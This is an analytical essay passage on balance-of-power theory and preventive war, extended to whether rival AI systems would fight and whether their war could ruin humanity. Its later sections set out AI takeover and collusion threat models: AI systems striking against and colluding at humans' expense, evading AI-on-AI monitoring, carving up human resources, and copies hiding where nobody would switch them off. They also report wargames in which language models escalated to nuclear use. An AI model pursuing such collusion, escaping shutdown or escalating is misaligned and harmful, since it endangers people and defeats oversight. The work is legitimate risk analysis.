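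### Whether one ruler would mean fewer wars

Domination might also save lives by ending wars between great powers. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study of when states strike first, lists world empire as one of four kinds of international system that have produced peace. Its example is Rome, which attacked supposed threats until none remained. It also counts the balance of power as a source of peace, because outsiders normally help the side that is likely to lose. But if a state is growing too strong by natural means, the same logic may require a preventive war.

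David Hume argued in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) that Alexander the Great's successors were prudent to be jealous of one another's power, because their jealousy kept their kingdoms separate for several ages. Alexander's generals had divided his empire after he died. When one of them, Antigonus, threatened to reunite it, the others combined and defeated him at Ipsus in 301 BCE. But two of the separate kingdoms, Egypt and Syria, then fought each other in six wars. If Antigonus had won, their subjects might have lived through fewer wars, or they might have had civil wars instead.

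In *On the Common Saying* (1793), the philosopher Immanuel Kant warned that a peace under one ruler could lead to "the most fearful despotism", which he thought had already happened more than once in states that grew too large. Subjects of such an empire have no foreign power to flee to or ask for help. Jews who escaped from Germany in the 1930s survived because there were countries that Germany did not control. Counts of war deaths leave out this benefit of having several independent powers.

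### When fear is a good enough reason

Even if domination would be terrible, a state may be able to prevent it without war, or the danger may be imaginary. Vattel's rule addresses both possibilities by tying the right to strike first to the probability and size of the danger. In *Of War*, the third book of *The Law of Nations*, he adds that if a neighbour starts arming, a government should first ask why. If it has good reason to doubt the answer, it can demand guarantees, and a refusal counts as evidence of bad intentions. But it should accept the word of a neighbour that has never behaved treacherously.

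Vattel thought states would lose little by observing these limits. He wrote that perhaps no state had ever gained much power without giving others a just cause of complaint, so alert states would have a lawful chance to stop it. He thought Europe should have helped France when Emperor Charles V seized Milan in the sixteenth century. Germany in the 1930s supports only half of this argument. It gave its neighbours plenty of lawful reasons to act, but Britain and France acted only after it had taken over Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories.

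The balance of power can also encourage the wars it is supposed to limit. According to *Vattel, the Balance of Power, and the Moral Justification of War* (2021), the principle offers a powerful justification for preventive war, and Vattel doubted that it reliably limited fighting.

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer is troubled by Vattel's verdict that the coalition of 1701 had been too suspicious. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he asks how many of the British soldiers who went to the continent with the Duke of Marlborough ever came home, and whether anyone bothered to count. He allows a state to strike first only if its opponent clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would make the danger much greater. A shift in the balance of power does not meet these conditions. *Just War Against Iraq in 2003?* quotes his remark that the standard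 behind preventive wars exists only "in the mind's eye" and has nothing to do with the immediate security of borders.

A defender of the War of the Spanish Succession can answer that France and Spain stayed separate because the war made Philip renounce the French throne. This is hard to test, because no disaster follows whether a war prevented one or none was coming. Walzer's conditions avoid the problem by requiring evidence from before the war. The coalition that fought Louis XIV had less of this evidence than Britain and France had in 1939, after Germany had broken its promises over Czechoslovakia and invaded Poland.

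### Kant, Cobden and Bright against the balance

Kant thought it a fantasy that a balance of power could bring lasting peace. He compared it to a house in a story by Jonathan Swift, built in such perfect balance that it collapsed when a sparrow landed on it. The crisis of 1914 fits the comparison well because it began with one assassination, although the balance of power had lasted 99 years by then. Bull considered peace a secondary aim of the balance, so he would not have counted a war as proof that it had failed.

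Kant wanted states to submit to enforceable common laws. He expected the rising cost of armies and debt to push them toward this, because governments would eventually have to let the people who paid for wars decide whether to fight. He wrote that in his own time the head of state lost nothing by going to war. No such system of law existed in 1805, and the League of Nations was too weak to provide one in 1939. Kant's argument therefore bears less on whether a government should have fought in those years than on its share of responsibility for having no better option. Letting taxpayers decide would also exclude foreign bystanders, since a vote among British taxpayers in 1807 would not have included anyone in Copenhagen.

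Cobden doubted that the balance of power existed at all. In *England, Ireland, and America* (1835), he called the attempt to maintain it a "fruitful source of wars". A year later he compared definitions by Vattel and two other writers, found that they contradicted one another and dismissed the idea as a "chimera". He pointed out that countries gain strength from education, industry and invention as well as from conquest. Francis Bacon had advised princes to stop their neighbours from growing too strong through territory or trade. Cobden replied that this rule would entitle the Russians to attack British steam engines.

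The 1860 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* answered the charge that the balance of power was a chimera. It argued that a state could hold any amount of fairly acquired power, as long as another state or an alliance could stop it from harming a weaker neighbour at will.

Cobden had other objections that a better definition does not answer. He argued that in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries Britain praised the balance while taking Gibraltar from Spain, Canada from France and the Cape from the Dutch. In his view, the British people were the victims of this policy, which left them with a debt of 800 million pounds. He held that small states usually survived without help from the balance, because geography, language, law and patriotism made them hard to absorb. He also thought that war had strengthened the French Revolution, which might have developed less violently if Britain had left it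 alone.

There is some truth in this, since Napoleon rose to power through the army. But France declared war on Austria in 1792 and on Britain the following year, so leaving it alone was not entirely up to Britain. Language and patriotism did not keep Poland from losing its independence for more than a century. They might eventually have broken up a German empire in eastern Europe, but probably too late to save most of the people targeted by Generalplan Ost.

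Cobden's ally John Bright argued that these wars gave noblemen jobs at the taxpayers' expense. In an 1858 speech that Liberty Fund reprints in part, he called the love of the balance of power "a gigantic system of out-door relief for the aristocracy". Outdoor relief was public support for paupers who lived outside the workhouse. Sturge (1907), in *Bright’s Speeches on War*, notes that Bright never condemned all war. He judged the Crimean War on its merits, and he left the government in 1882 over the British bombardment of Alexandria.

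Bright's attack casts doubt on the probabilities that Vattel's rule depends on, because people who estimate the danger are likely to overestimate it if they also get commands and salaries from a war. The attack does not refute the case for any particular war, since a war can be necessary even if it enriches a duke.

### What goes on the scales

Vattel's rule also leaves out what third parties, such as families in neutral Denmark, lose if the threatened state fights. It measures a danger only by what that state could lose. Vattel was not indifferent to human life, though. He wanted governments to declare war openly, partly for the sake of the other side's subjects, because the threat might lead their ruler to agree to terms.

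In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that all the harm a war does, including harm to bystanders, counts against it, while only some of its benefits count in its favour, mainly those that belong to its just cause. If a war happens to end an economic depression, the recovery does not help to justify the killing. By this standard, the defeat of Napoleon helps to justify Britain's war, but the colonies Britain gained do not. Hurka allows a government to give its own citizens' lives extra weight, within limits, but not to ignore everyone else's.

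Suppose a state faces a 50 percent chance of conquest. The conqueror would kill 10 million of its people and 4 million bystanders in other countries. A war would prevent the conquest but kill 2 million of the state's people and 4 million bystanders. The example leaves out deaths on the conqueror's side for simplicity.

| What the government counts | Deaths avoided, on average | Deaths the war causes | Does the war save lives? |
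|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own people | 5 million | 2 million | Yes |
| Also the bystanders the war would kill | 5 million | 6 million | No |
| Also the bystanders the conqueror would kill | 7 million | 6 million | Yes |
| The same people, if the war has a 75% chance of success | 5.25 million | 6 million | No |

Vattel's rule corresponds to the top row. Counting bystanders can make a war look worse or better, depending on what the conqueror would have done to them. The chance of success also matters. France's enemies needed seven coalitions to defeat it, and many people died in the early coalitions' wars, which did not stop Napoleon.

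The table assigns no value to independence, which many governments would have considered worth some deaths. People often risk their own lives for it, and a government can reasonably take that into account. It is much harder to justify the death of a hungry Norwegian for the sake of Austria's independence.

Proportion also applies to each decision within a war. Walzer thinks the threat of a Nazi victory was so extreme that Britain was justified in bombing German cities while it had no other way to fight back. He calls this a supreme emergency, and thinks it ended once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the danger had receded. Similar reasoning applies to hunger. The need to defeat Germany could justify diverting ships from India only if the war effort needed them, and it could not justify keeping food from Greeks when relief did the Allies no harm. Many of the bystanders'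 deaths could therefore have been unjustified even in a just war.

### Sharing the blame

Blaming the power that sought dominance is easy to justify for the war that began in 1939, when Germany attacked Poland without any reasonable excuse. It is harder to justify for 1914, because historians still disagree about whether Germany was making a bid for dominance. Vattel thought that a war could not be just on both sides, but that both sides could sincerely believe they were right. When that happens, each side blames the other for every death, and the question of who is responsible for the bystanders' deaths remains unsettled.

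Blame can also belong to more than one party. A reckless driver who forces another car off the road is responsible for the danger, but the second driver still has to avoid people on the pavement if possible. Germany and Japan created the danger in the Second World War, but that does not excuse British ministers' decision about how much grain to send to Bengal. Britain had even less excuse at Copenhagen in 1807, because Denmark had not threatened it.

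The allies also had their own aims. They left Poland divided in 1815, and Polish families who had suffered in the war could reasonably blame Russia, Prussia and Austria for that, as well as Napoleon for his invasions. *The Balance of Power in International Law* mentions a similar complaint from Pasquale Fiore, a nineteenth-century Italian jurist, who said that balance-of-power politics hurt small countries and gave Italy's loss of Nice and Savoy to France as an example. His French translator added a note accusing the Italians of bad grace, since French intervention had made their unification possible.

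### Whether a bystander could accept the bargain

One way to judge such a war is to ask whether the bystanders, who were not consulted, could reasonably have accepted it. For this test, they know what the war and the conqueror's victory would each do to their region, but not whether they themselves would be among the dead. They could reasonably accept the war if it gave them and their families better prospects than the conqueror's victory, and they could also insist that the powers avoid every death they can. The test is lenient, because a woman who knew that she would starve would not have this reason to accept the war. Some philosophers think her objection should count for more than everyone else's improved odds.

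Poles in 1939, whose country had only resisted an invasion, could accept that the result justified the deaths. Roughly one in six of Poland's people died, but German forces killed most of them, and under Generalplan Ost Germany would have driven most of the survivors from their homes and killed many of them. Soviet domination after 1945 was bad for Poland, but far better than what the Germans had planned.

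The answer is less clear for a farm labourer in Bengal. German plans for eastern Europe did not affect him, and a British victory did not by itself guarantee him independence. He did have reason to want Japan kept out, because the famine on Java shows what a Japanese occupation could do. Indians disagreed. About two and a half million served in Britain's Indian Army, many for the pay, while the nationalist leader Subhas Chandra Bose raised an army to fight alongside Japan. A Bengali could reasonably accept the war against Japan and still reject the way Britain fought it, since Britain could have protected him without refusing to send grain.

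The First World War brought East Africa's carriers hardly any benefit that could justify the deaths among them. Their campaign had almost no effect on who won in Europe, and victory only gave some of them a new colonial ruler.

The answer varies even more for the wars against Napoleon. Many Spaniards and Portuguese joined the resistance, which suggests they thought it worth the risk, though those who fought were no longer bystanders. A peasant family near Coimbra could reasonably want the French gone and still object to a plan that destroyed their food. Polish peasants had gained personal freedom under Napoleon and had little to hope for from his defeat. People in Copenhagen had the least reason to think the result justified the deaths, because they were at peace until the British attacked.

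## Whether AI systems of equal strength would fight

Some people hope a balance of power among AI systems would keep any one of them from ruling over humans. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015, Altman thought many AI systems would probably stop the occasional bad actor, and that one system was unlikely to become vastly stronger than all the others. Musk wanted as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group could use it to dominate. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that smarter, well-behaved AI systems would take down badly behaved ones, as police forces and armies do with people. The science fiction writer David Brin has proposed making AI systems hold one another to account.

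This hope is close to Bull's case for the balance of power among states. It predicts that no system would dominate, but the systems could still fight a good deal. The argument against relying on it is that AI systems of roughly equal strength would sometimes go to war, and that their war could ruin humans as a side effect. The first premise needs a defence because, by Fearon's argument, both sides would do better to settle, and capable AI systems should be able to work that out.

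### Acting for others or for themselves

AI systems could fight on behalf of rival states or companies, which would choose the aims. Armed forces already use AI for advice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a military planning tool that runs on a language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models may still shape the options leaders see.

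Building AI systems that do exactly what their owners want would not prevent such wars, because the owners may want incompatible things. Companies seem less likely to fight than states. A commenter on *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about two states racing to build advanced AI, doubts that staff at rival AI companies would want to bomb one another, since some of them are friends. The essay's author replies that governments would probably step in once a company began to gain great power.

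AI systems could also fight for aims of their own. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with ours, and can reason about an opponent's next move. They would also need some way to act together. Goldstein suggests that they might first go on strike against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research, and eventually raise forces to protect themselves. The paper is about wars between AI and humanity, and some of its reasons apply better than others to wars among AI systems.

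### Why they might fight

Two sides that disagree about who would win may have no bargaining range. Let *a* and *b* be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *d* the share of the prize that a war would destroy. No division satisfies both sides if

(*a* + *b*) × (1 − *d*) > 1

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, could fight a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 60 percent chance. To settle without fighting, A would want at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the prize and B would want at least 48 percent. That adds up to 104 percent, so no split would satisfy both. If they agreed on the odds, their minimum shares would add up to only 80 percent, and they could share the rest.

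Goldstein gives several reasons why estimates of AI strength could be badly wrong. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Developers cannot read a trained system's plans from its inner workings, and the system may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike its training. Each side also has a reason to bluff. These problems would also exist between two AI systems, but Goldstein's other reasons, such as human overconfidence and the difference in speed between people and machines, mostly would not apply. Two systems trained in similar ways might even make the same mistakes about the odds, and a shared estimate would be enough for a settlement.

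Uneven growth is a more serious problem. AI systems gain strength from more computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they can help design their successors. Suppose A doubles its strength every four months and B every six. If they are equal today, A will be twice as strong as B in a year. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, A's chance will have risen from 50 to 67 percent. If the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 5 by fighting, B expects 45 from fighting now but can count on at most 38 from a settlement next year. This is a commitment problem caused by a difference in growth rates that perhaps neither side chose. Rough equality among fast-growing systems might also last only months, whereas the balance of 1815 lasted for decades.

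Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that gradual growth need not lead to war, because the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain. Sudden jumps are therefore the most dangerous. Bargains are also harder to reach when the prize makes its holder stronger, as in Powell's work on wars over territory. Goldstein's examples are an AI system's freedom to improve itself and a switch that lets humans turn it off. Two AI systems might dispute data centres, which house the chips they run on, and whichever system gained more of them would become stronger.

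A system that wanted only a modest share would also have trouble proving it. Its rival could not read its aims directly, and a system with much larger aims would have reason to make the same promise. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* raises a similar worry about treaties when AI systems serve states. A missile test is visible from abroad, but a state could test or copy an AI system in secret. Other states might not know whether the system was already inside their radar or military communications.

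The two sides might fail to limit a war once it began. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. If the other side will hold back with probability *q*, restraint yields 0.4*q* on average and total war yields 0.1 + 0.2*q*, so restraint is the better choice only if *q* is above one half. Human armies have reached that level of confidence by using obvious stopping places, such as coastlines or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Two AI systems would resemble each other more than either resembles a human state, so they could probably find stopping places too. They might agree to spare data centres, for example, but that would not necessarily protect people living nearby.

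### Why they might settle

Equal strength can discourage an attack. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that a state with only a slight lead has little reason to strike first, and that war becomes less attractive if AI helps defenders more than attackers. The essay cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI and security, who suggest that cyberattacks and drone swarms would favour attackers at first but defenders later, as defenders found and closed the gaps in their defences. It also notes that people have often misjudged which side has the advantage, as they did before 1914. Organski's power transition theory predicts instead that equality makes war more likely, and his warning about a rival that is catching up seems especially relevant to AI systems.

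AI systems might also be better than human leaders at seeing where a crisis is heading. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could take in more information, consider more outcomes and judge their own uncertainty more accurately. They could also search through many more possible settlements and monitor whichever one the parties chose. But these skills do not guarantee cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which groups of language models shared a resource such as a fishing lake. The best of the 15 models tested avoided exhausting the resource in only 54 percent of cases. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

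Checkable promises could make more difference because they would address the commitment problem directly. In one idea from game theory, each player submits a computer program, and the programs read each other's code before they act. Suppose a program follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise attack". If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player who changes a line to cheat provokes an attack, so neither has a reason to change anything.

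In theoretical models, a system can commit to peace by showing its rival its program, which is short enough to check. But a modern AI system contains billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, and it could show its rival one version of itself while keeping another hidden. Hammond and colleagues write that many results on such commitments are still theoretical, and they warn that commitments can also serve as threats. A system that can commit to peace can also commit to attacking unless its rival meets its demands.

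Copies of one AI system might have no reason to fight if they shared a goal and it did not matter which copy achieved it. But copies that serve different owners would have different goals.

Separate systems could instead merge their aims, which some writers on AI call a "values handshake". If A had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, A and B could build a successor that gives A's aims 60 percent of the weight and B's 40 percent. Each would get about what it expects from a war, without the destruction. Once both had handed over everything they controlled, neither could go back on the deal. Before that, each would have to check the successor's aims and confirm that the other had held nothing back, so verification would again be difficult. States that depended on their own AI systems would probably not allow such a merger.

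The premise requires only an occasional war. If each serious dispute between AI systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war in 1,000 disputes would be about 63 percent. Systems that act much faster than governments might get through that many disputes quickly. The premise is therefore plausible for AI systems that remain separate and cannot verify one another's promises. It is much less plausible for systems that can merge, and nobody knows yet whether merging is possible.

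Easy cooperation among AI systems would pose a different danger from conflict. Two systems with different goals might both do better by working together at humans' expense, and they could do so without anyone programming them to. Hammond and colleagues treat such collusion as a risk alongside conflict, partly because some safety plans rely on one AI system to monitor another, and so assume that the two won't collude.

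A peaceful settlement could also leave humans with nothing. Suppose AI systems A and B each control 30 percent of the world's resources, and humans hold the other 40 percent but can no longer defend it. A and B could settle their quarrel and remain equal by taking 20 percent each, much as Poland's neighbors divided Poland to preserve the balance among themselves.

### Language models in simulated crises

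Nobody has observed a war between AI systems, but researchers have made language models play the leaders of rival states. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of eight imaginary nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the crisis lasted 14 simulated days and the models chose from 27 options, from negotiating to starting a war. All five models were prone to sudden escalation. They armed against one another even when the game began peacefully, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

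In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games between two nuclear-armed states, and each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

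At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, someone threatened a strategic strike, which could destroy the enemy's homeland. No player used any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side made a nuclear threat or took another nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

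Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against its copy. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this rule caused all-out war twice as often as the models' own choices did. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, both of which stopped short of all-out war.

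In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every time there was no deadline, usually without using nuclear weapons. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time. A short test could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Games between copies of the same model show that having the same model on both sides does not guarantee peace. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. The copies had opposing roles, so these games do not show what copies with a shared aim would do.

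The rules of the game may explain much of the escalation. In each turn, the player who chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player who made concessions would usually lose territory. The game also offers weaker support for the logic of preventive war than it seems to. In every game about a rising power, the models reasoned about acting before their chance disappeared, but the instructions for those games included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

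League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, found much less escalation than Payne in a game with different rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether letting players set their own goals or letting them choose their moves freely made the results differ from Payne's.

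Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the models' training data as the cause instead. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson report another sign that models may repeat their training data. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

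Jensen and colleagues tested the advice eight models gave on single decisions. They used 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers about escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent) than when advising the United States (10 percent).

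A rate of 2 percent is closer to Payne's 95 percent than it looks. His games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, pressure from an opponent who is also escalating, and the choice of models.

The models in Jensen and colleagues' study also often refused to cooperate on arms control, and two of them refused about 70 percent of the time. But when the researchers repeated a few of these questions and allowed other answers, 14 of 24 responses rejected the given options and instead proposed cooperating with conditions. Offering only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" can therefore make a model look more hostile than it is.

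These experiments are most informative about AI systems that advise or act for states. They show that such systems can escalate quickly and give inconsistent advice, though newer models may behave differently. Panda and Reddie object that games of this kind show how models behave rather than how human leaders would, but that matters less when the question is about AI. However, the models were playing human leaders with human concerns, such as territory and prestige, so the results are weak evidence of what AI systems would do to pursue their own aims. Payne's games also had only two players, so no third power could join the weaker side, as would have to happen for AI systems to keep one another in check.

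## Whether humans could be ruined by a war among AI systems

Even if AI systems of roughly equal strength do go to war, the argument that their war would ruin humans needs three more premises: the fighting reaches what people need to live, such as power, food and clean water; the limits that restrained destruction in earlier wars are weak or missing; and the damage is too great to repair. "Ruin" here means extinction or a collapse from which the survivors could never recover, so a disaster on the scale of the world wars would not count.

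### How the fighting could reach power, food and air

AI systems run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling water and network connections. People depend on the same supplies, because electric pumps deliver their water and shops order food over the internet. If system A cuts power to the region around system B's data centres, it shuts down both B and the pumps. The harm to residents is collateral, because the blackout would serve A just as well if nobody lived there.

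B could build its own power station, which would give A less reason to attack the public grid. But B would still need fuel, spare parts and new chips, and A could attack the railways, ports and factories that supply them. B might also keep copies of itself on computers in banks and hospitals, giving A a reason to attack those too. Keeping the war away from everyone else's supplies seems possible, but only if both sides try.

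AI systems that fight for states could also use the states' weapons. Michael Klare, an American scholar of peace and security, describes this danger in Truthdig's *The Dangers of Fighting Wars With AI*. In 2023, he reported that the United States, Russia and China were all building or planning computer networks to help command their forces. In a 2020 American test, computers in Washington state processed data on simulated enemy forces in Arizona and sent firing instructions back to artillery there, reportedly within 20 seconds. Klare imagines a clash near Taiwan in which the American system orders heavy bombing of bases in China, China strikes back, and the American system responds with tactical nuclear weapons.

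Klare calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped cut the value of the American stock market by 10 percent before people could restore order. The comparison may understate the danger, because exchanges cancelled many of that day's strangest trades, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. However, Klare does not show that any government will let a computer launch nuclear weapons. He quotes the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre calling that "the ultimate human decision", and several nuclear-armed states have promised to leave it to humans, though their leaders might have only minutes to consider an AI system's advice. If nuclear weapons were used, they could cause famine in countries outside the war.

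*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways that AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It presents them as possibilities to avoid, not predictions. In the scenario closest to a war among AI systems, countries automate their mines, farms and factories until they hardly need to trade with one another. Tens of millions of drones guard their borders. Leaders try to look tough by programming the drones to attack whenever someone crosses a certain line, but each counterattack crosses another line and sets off a larger response. Backing down would make the leaders look weak, so the fleets keep fighting until almost everyone is dead.

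In this scenario, governments adopt the drones partly because drones can fight each other without killing soldiers. Critch and Tsimerman do not explain how the fighting then kills people in countries that have no drones. The fleets could destroy ports and power stations, but that would not obviously starve a farming village on another continent.

Another of their scenarios involves a weapon that could reach such a village. Robotics companies with their own fleets go to war with governments, and one company releases lethal pathogens after making a vaccine for its staff. It hopes to trade the vaccine for its staff's safety, but the bargaining fails and most humans die. The company intends this harm, because the vaccine would have no bargaining value if nobody were in danger. Critch and Tsimerman count the drone war as intentional killing too, since they include any mass death that results from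 a wish to kill some people. By the definition used here, deaths in countries that neither fleet meant to attack would be collateral.

### NotPetya, an attack that spread

Digital attacks can be narrowly targeted. In December 2015, hackers switched off substations in western Ukraine and left about 230,000 customers without power for one to six hours. If AI systems could disable each other that precisely, people outside the war might hardly notice it.

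NotPetya, malicious software released in June 2017, was much less precise. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) calls it the most damaging cyberattack up to that time. Hackers from Russian military intelligence planted it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used to report their taxes. It collected passwords from each infected computer, copied itself across the network without human help and encrypted the computer's files. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to track the decryption codes, because their real purpose was to paralyse Ukraine's banks, firms and government. Russia denied responsibility.

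Most NotPetya infections were in Ukraine. PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017’s biggest cybersecurity incidents* cites an estimate of 80 percent, and reports that workers at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. But the malware also spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks around the world. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, its "indiscriminate design" meant that it also hit Russian businesses.

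The eight large companies in Crosignani and colleagues' study reported losses of about $1.8 billion, and their customers lost another $7.3 billion, four times as much. The drug company Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* describes how a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and 60 offices lost the use of its computers for surgery, cardiology and other critical work for about a week. Its patients were bystanders, and the harm to them was collateral because it was not needed to paralyse Ukraine.

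The damage had limits, however. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the companies' suppliers, or among the customers of their customers. Maersk finished reinstalling its computers in ten days and handled most of its business by hand in the meantime. The companies' customers kept their staff by drawing on savings and bank credit, and those with alternative suppliers lost less.

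NotPetya shows that a digital attack on one country can hurt people on other continents, but also that a working economy can absorb a large attack. A war that disabled banks, alternative suppliers and repair firms at once would remove much of what made the recovery quick. NotPetya does not show that harm has to spread, because the attackers could have made it check which country a network was in before doing any damage. A capable AI system could presumably write more careful code, but it would need some reason to do so.

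### What restrained earlier armies

Most of the limits on destruction in earlier wars came from what rulers needed or feared. The table compares these limits with what might happen in a war among AI systems.

| Limit | Earlier wars | War among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Need for labour | Armies needed peasants to grow food and carry supplies | Strong until machines can run mines, farms and factories without people |
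| Need for soldiers | Rulers depended on men who might desert or rebel | Weak if drones do the fighting |
| Need for taxes | Ruined people could not pay | Weak if machines produce most of the wealth |
| Fear of retaliation | An injured neutral might join the enemy | Depends on whether people still control weapons or the power supply |
| Law | Treaties often failed, but gave other states a reason to act | Could bind the owners of AI systems; much harder to apply to systems with no owner |
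| Sympathy | Relief reached Belgium and Greece, but did not end the wars | Depends on how developers train the systems |

AI systems' dependence on human labour is a good reason to doubt that they could ruin humans soon. An AI system that killed everyone who runs power stations would cut off its own electricity. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for the point at which AI systems, with their factories and robots, could survive and multiply without humans, and thinks this is plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees and suggests it could take 50 years or longer, because robotics and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected.

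Even before then, the need for labour would protect some people much better than others. If AI systems needed 50 million workers to keep their machines running, or 0.6 percent of a world population of 8 billion, they would have reason to feed those workers but not necessarily anyone else. Commanders in the Thirty Years' War similarly protected farmers with ploughs and expelled refugees. The workers would also be worth attacking, because killing B's engineers would weaken B. And a system that expected to lose the war next week might use up supplies that people would need next year, as an army might before leaving a village.

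In past wars, governments were restrained partly by the exhaustion of their soldiers and taxpayers. Russia's army was falling apart before Russia left the First World War, and Napoleon's losses left him fewer men to conscript. A government with drone fleets and automated factories could keep fighting long after its people wanted to stop. Automation could also save lives, since a battle between drones kills fewer soldiers than a battle between armies. Whether automation is better for bystanders overall depends on how much longer the war lasts and what the drones target.

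### Whether people could fight back or choose a side

People could try to protect themselves by threatening to cut the power to data centres. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable foundation, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that this threat might not work for long. Even AI systems no smarter than people could become dangerous through their numbers. Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system would take 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations, and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second:

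10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could run roughly 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers. By paying or tricking people, they could also rent property where nobody would think to switch them off.

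Karnofsky argued that a balance of power among AI systems would not keep them from bringing down civilisation if their goals differ from ours and they are willing to work together. In that case, he wrote, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

This reply works against a united group of AI systems, but systems at war are not united. Suppose two warring AI systems each control 45 percent of the world's resources and humans control 10 percent. Whichever side the humans join will have 55 percent, so both sides have reason to seek their support. E, the weakest of the five imaginary powers, had the same advantage, since B and C could not outweigh A without it. Fighting among AI systems might also give people time to regain control of some of them.

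Being useful to both sides can be dangerous, though. In 1807, Britain bombarded Copenhagen to keep Denmark's valuable fleet from France. If A could not win people over, it might destroy their power stations so that B could not use them. Humans would also need to act together to bargain with either side. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, where AI systems seize power, people split into two camps and fight one another. Karnofsky's point about resources becomes more convincing as the human share shrinks. If A had 52 percent, B had 47 and humans had 1, people could not change the outcome by joining B.

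### Whether AI systems would care who got hurt

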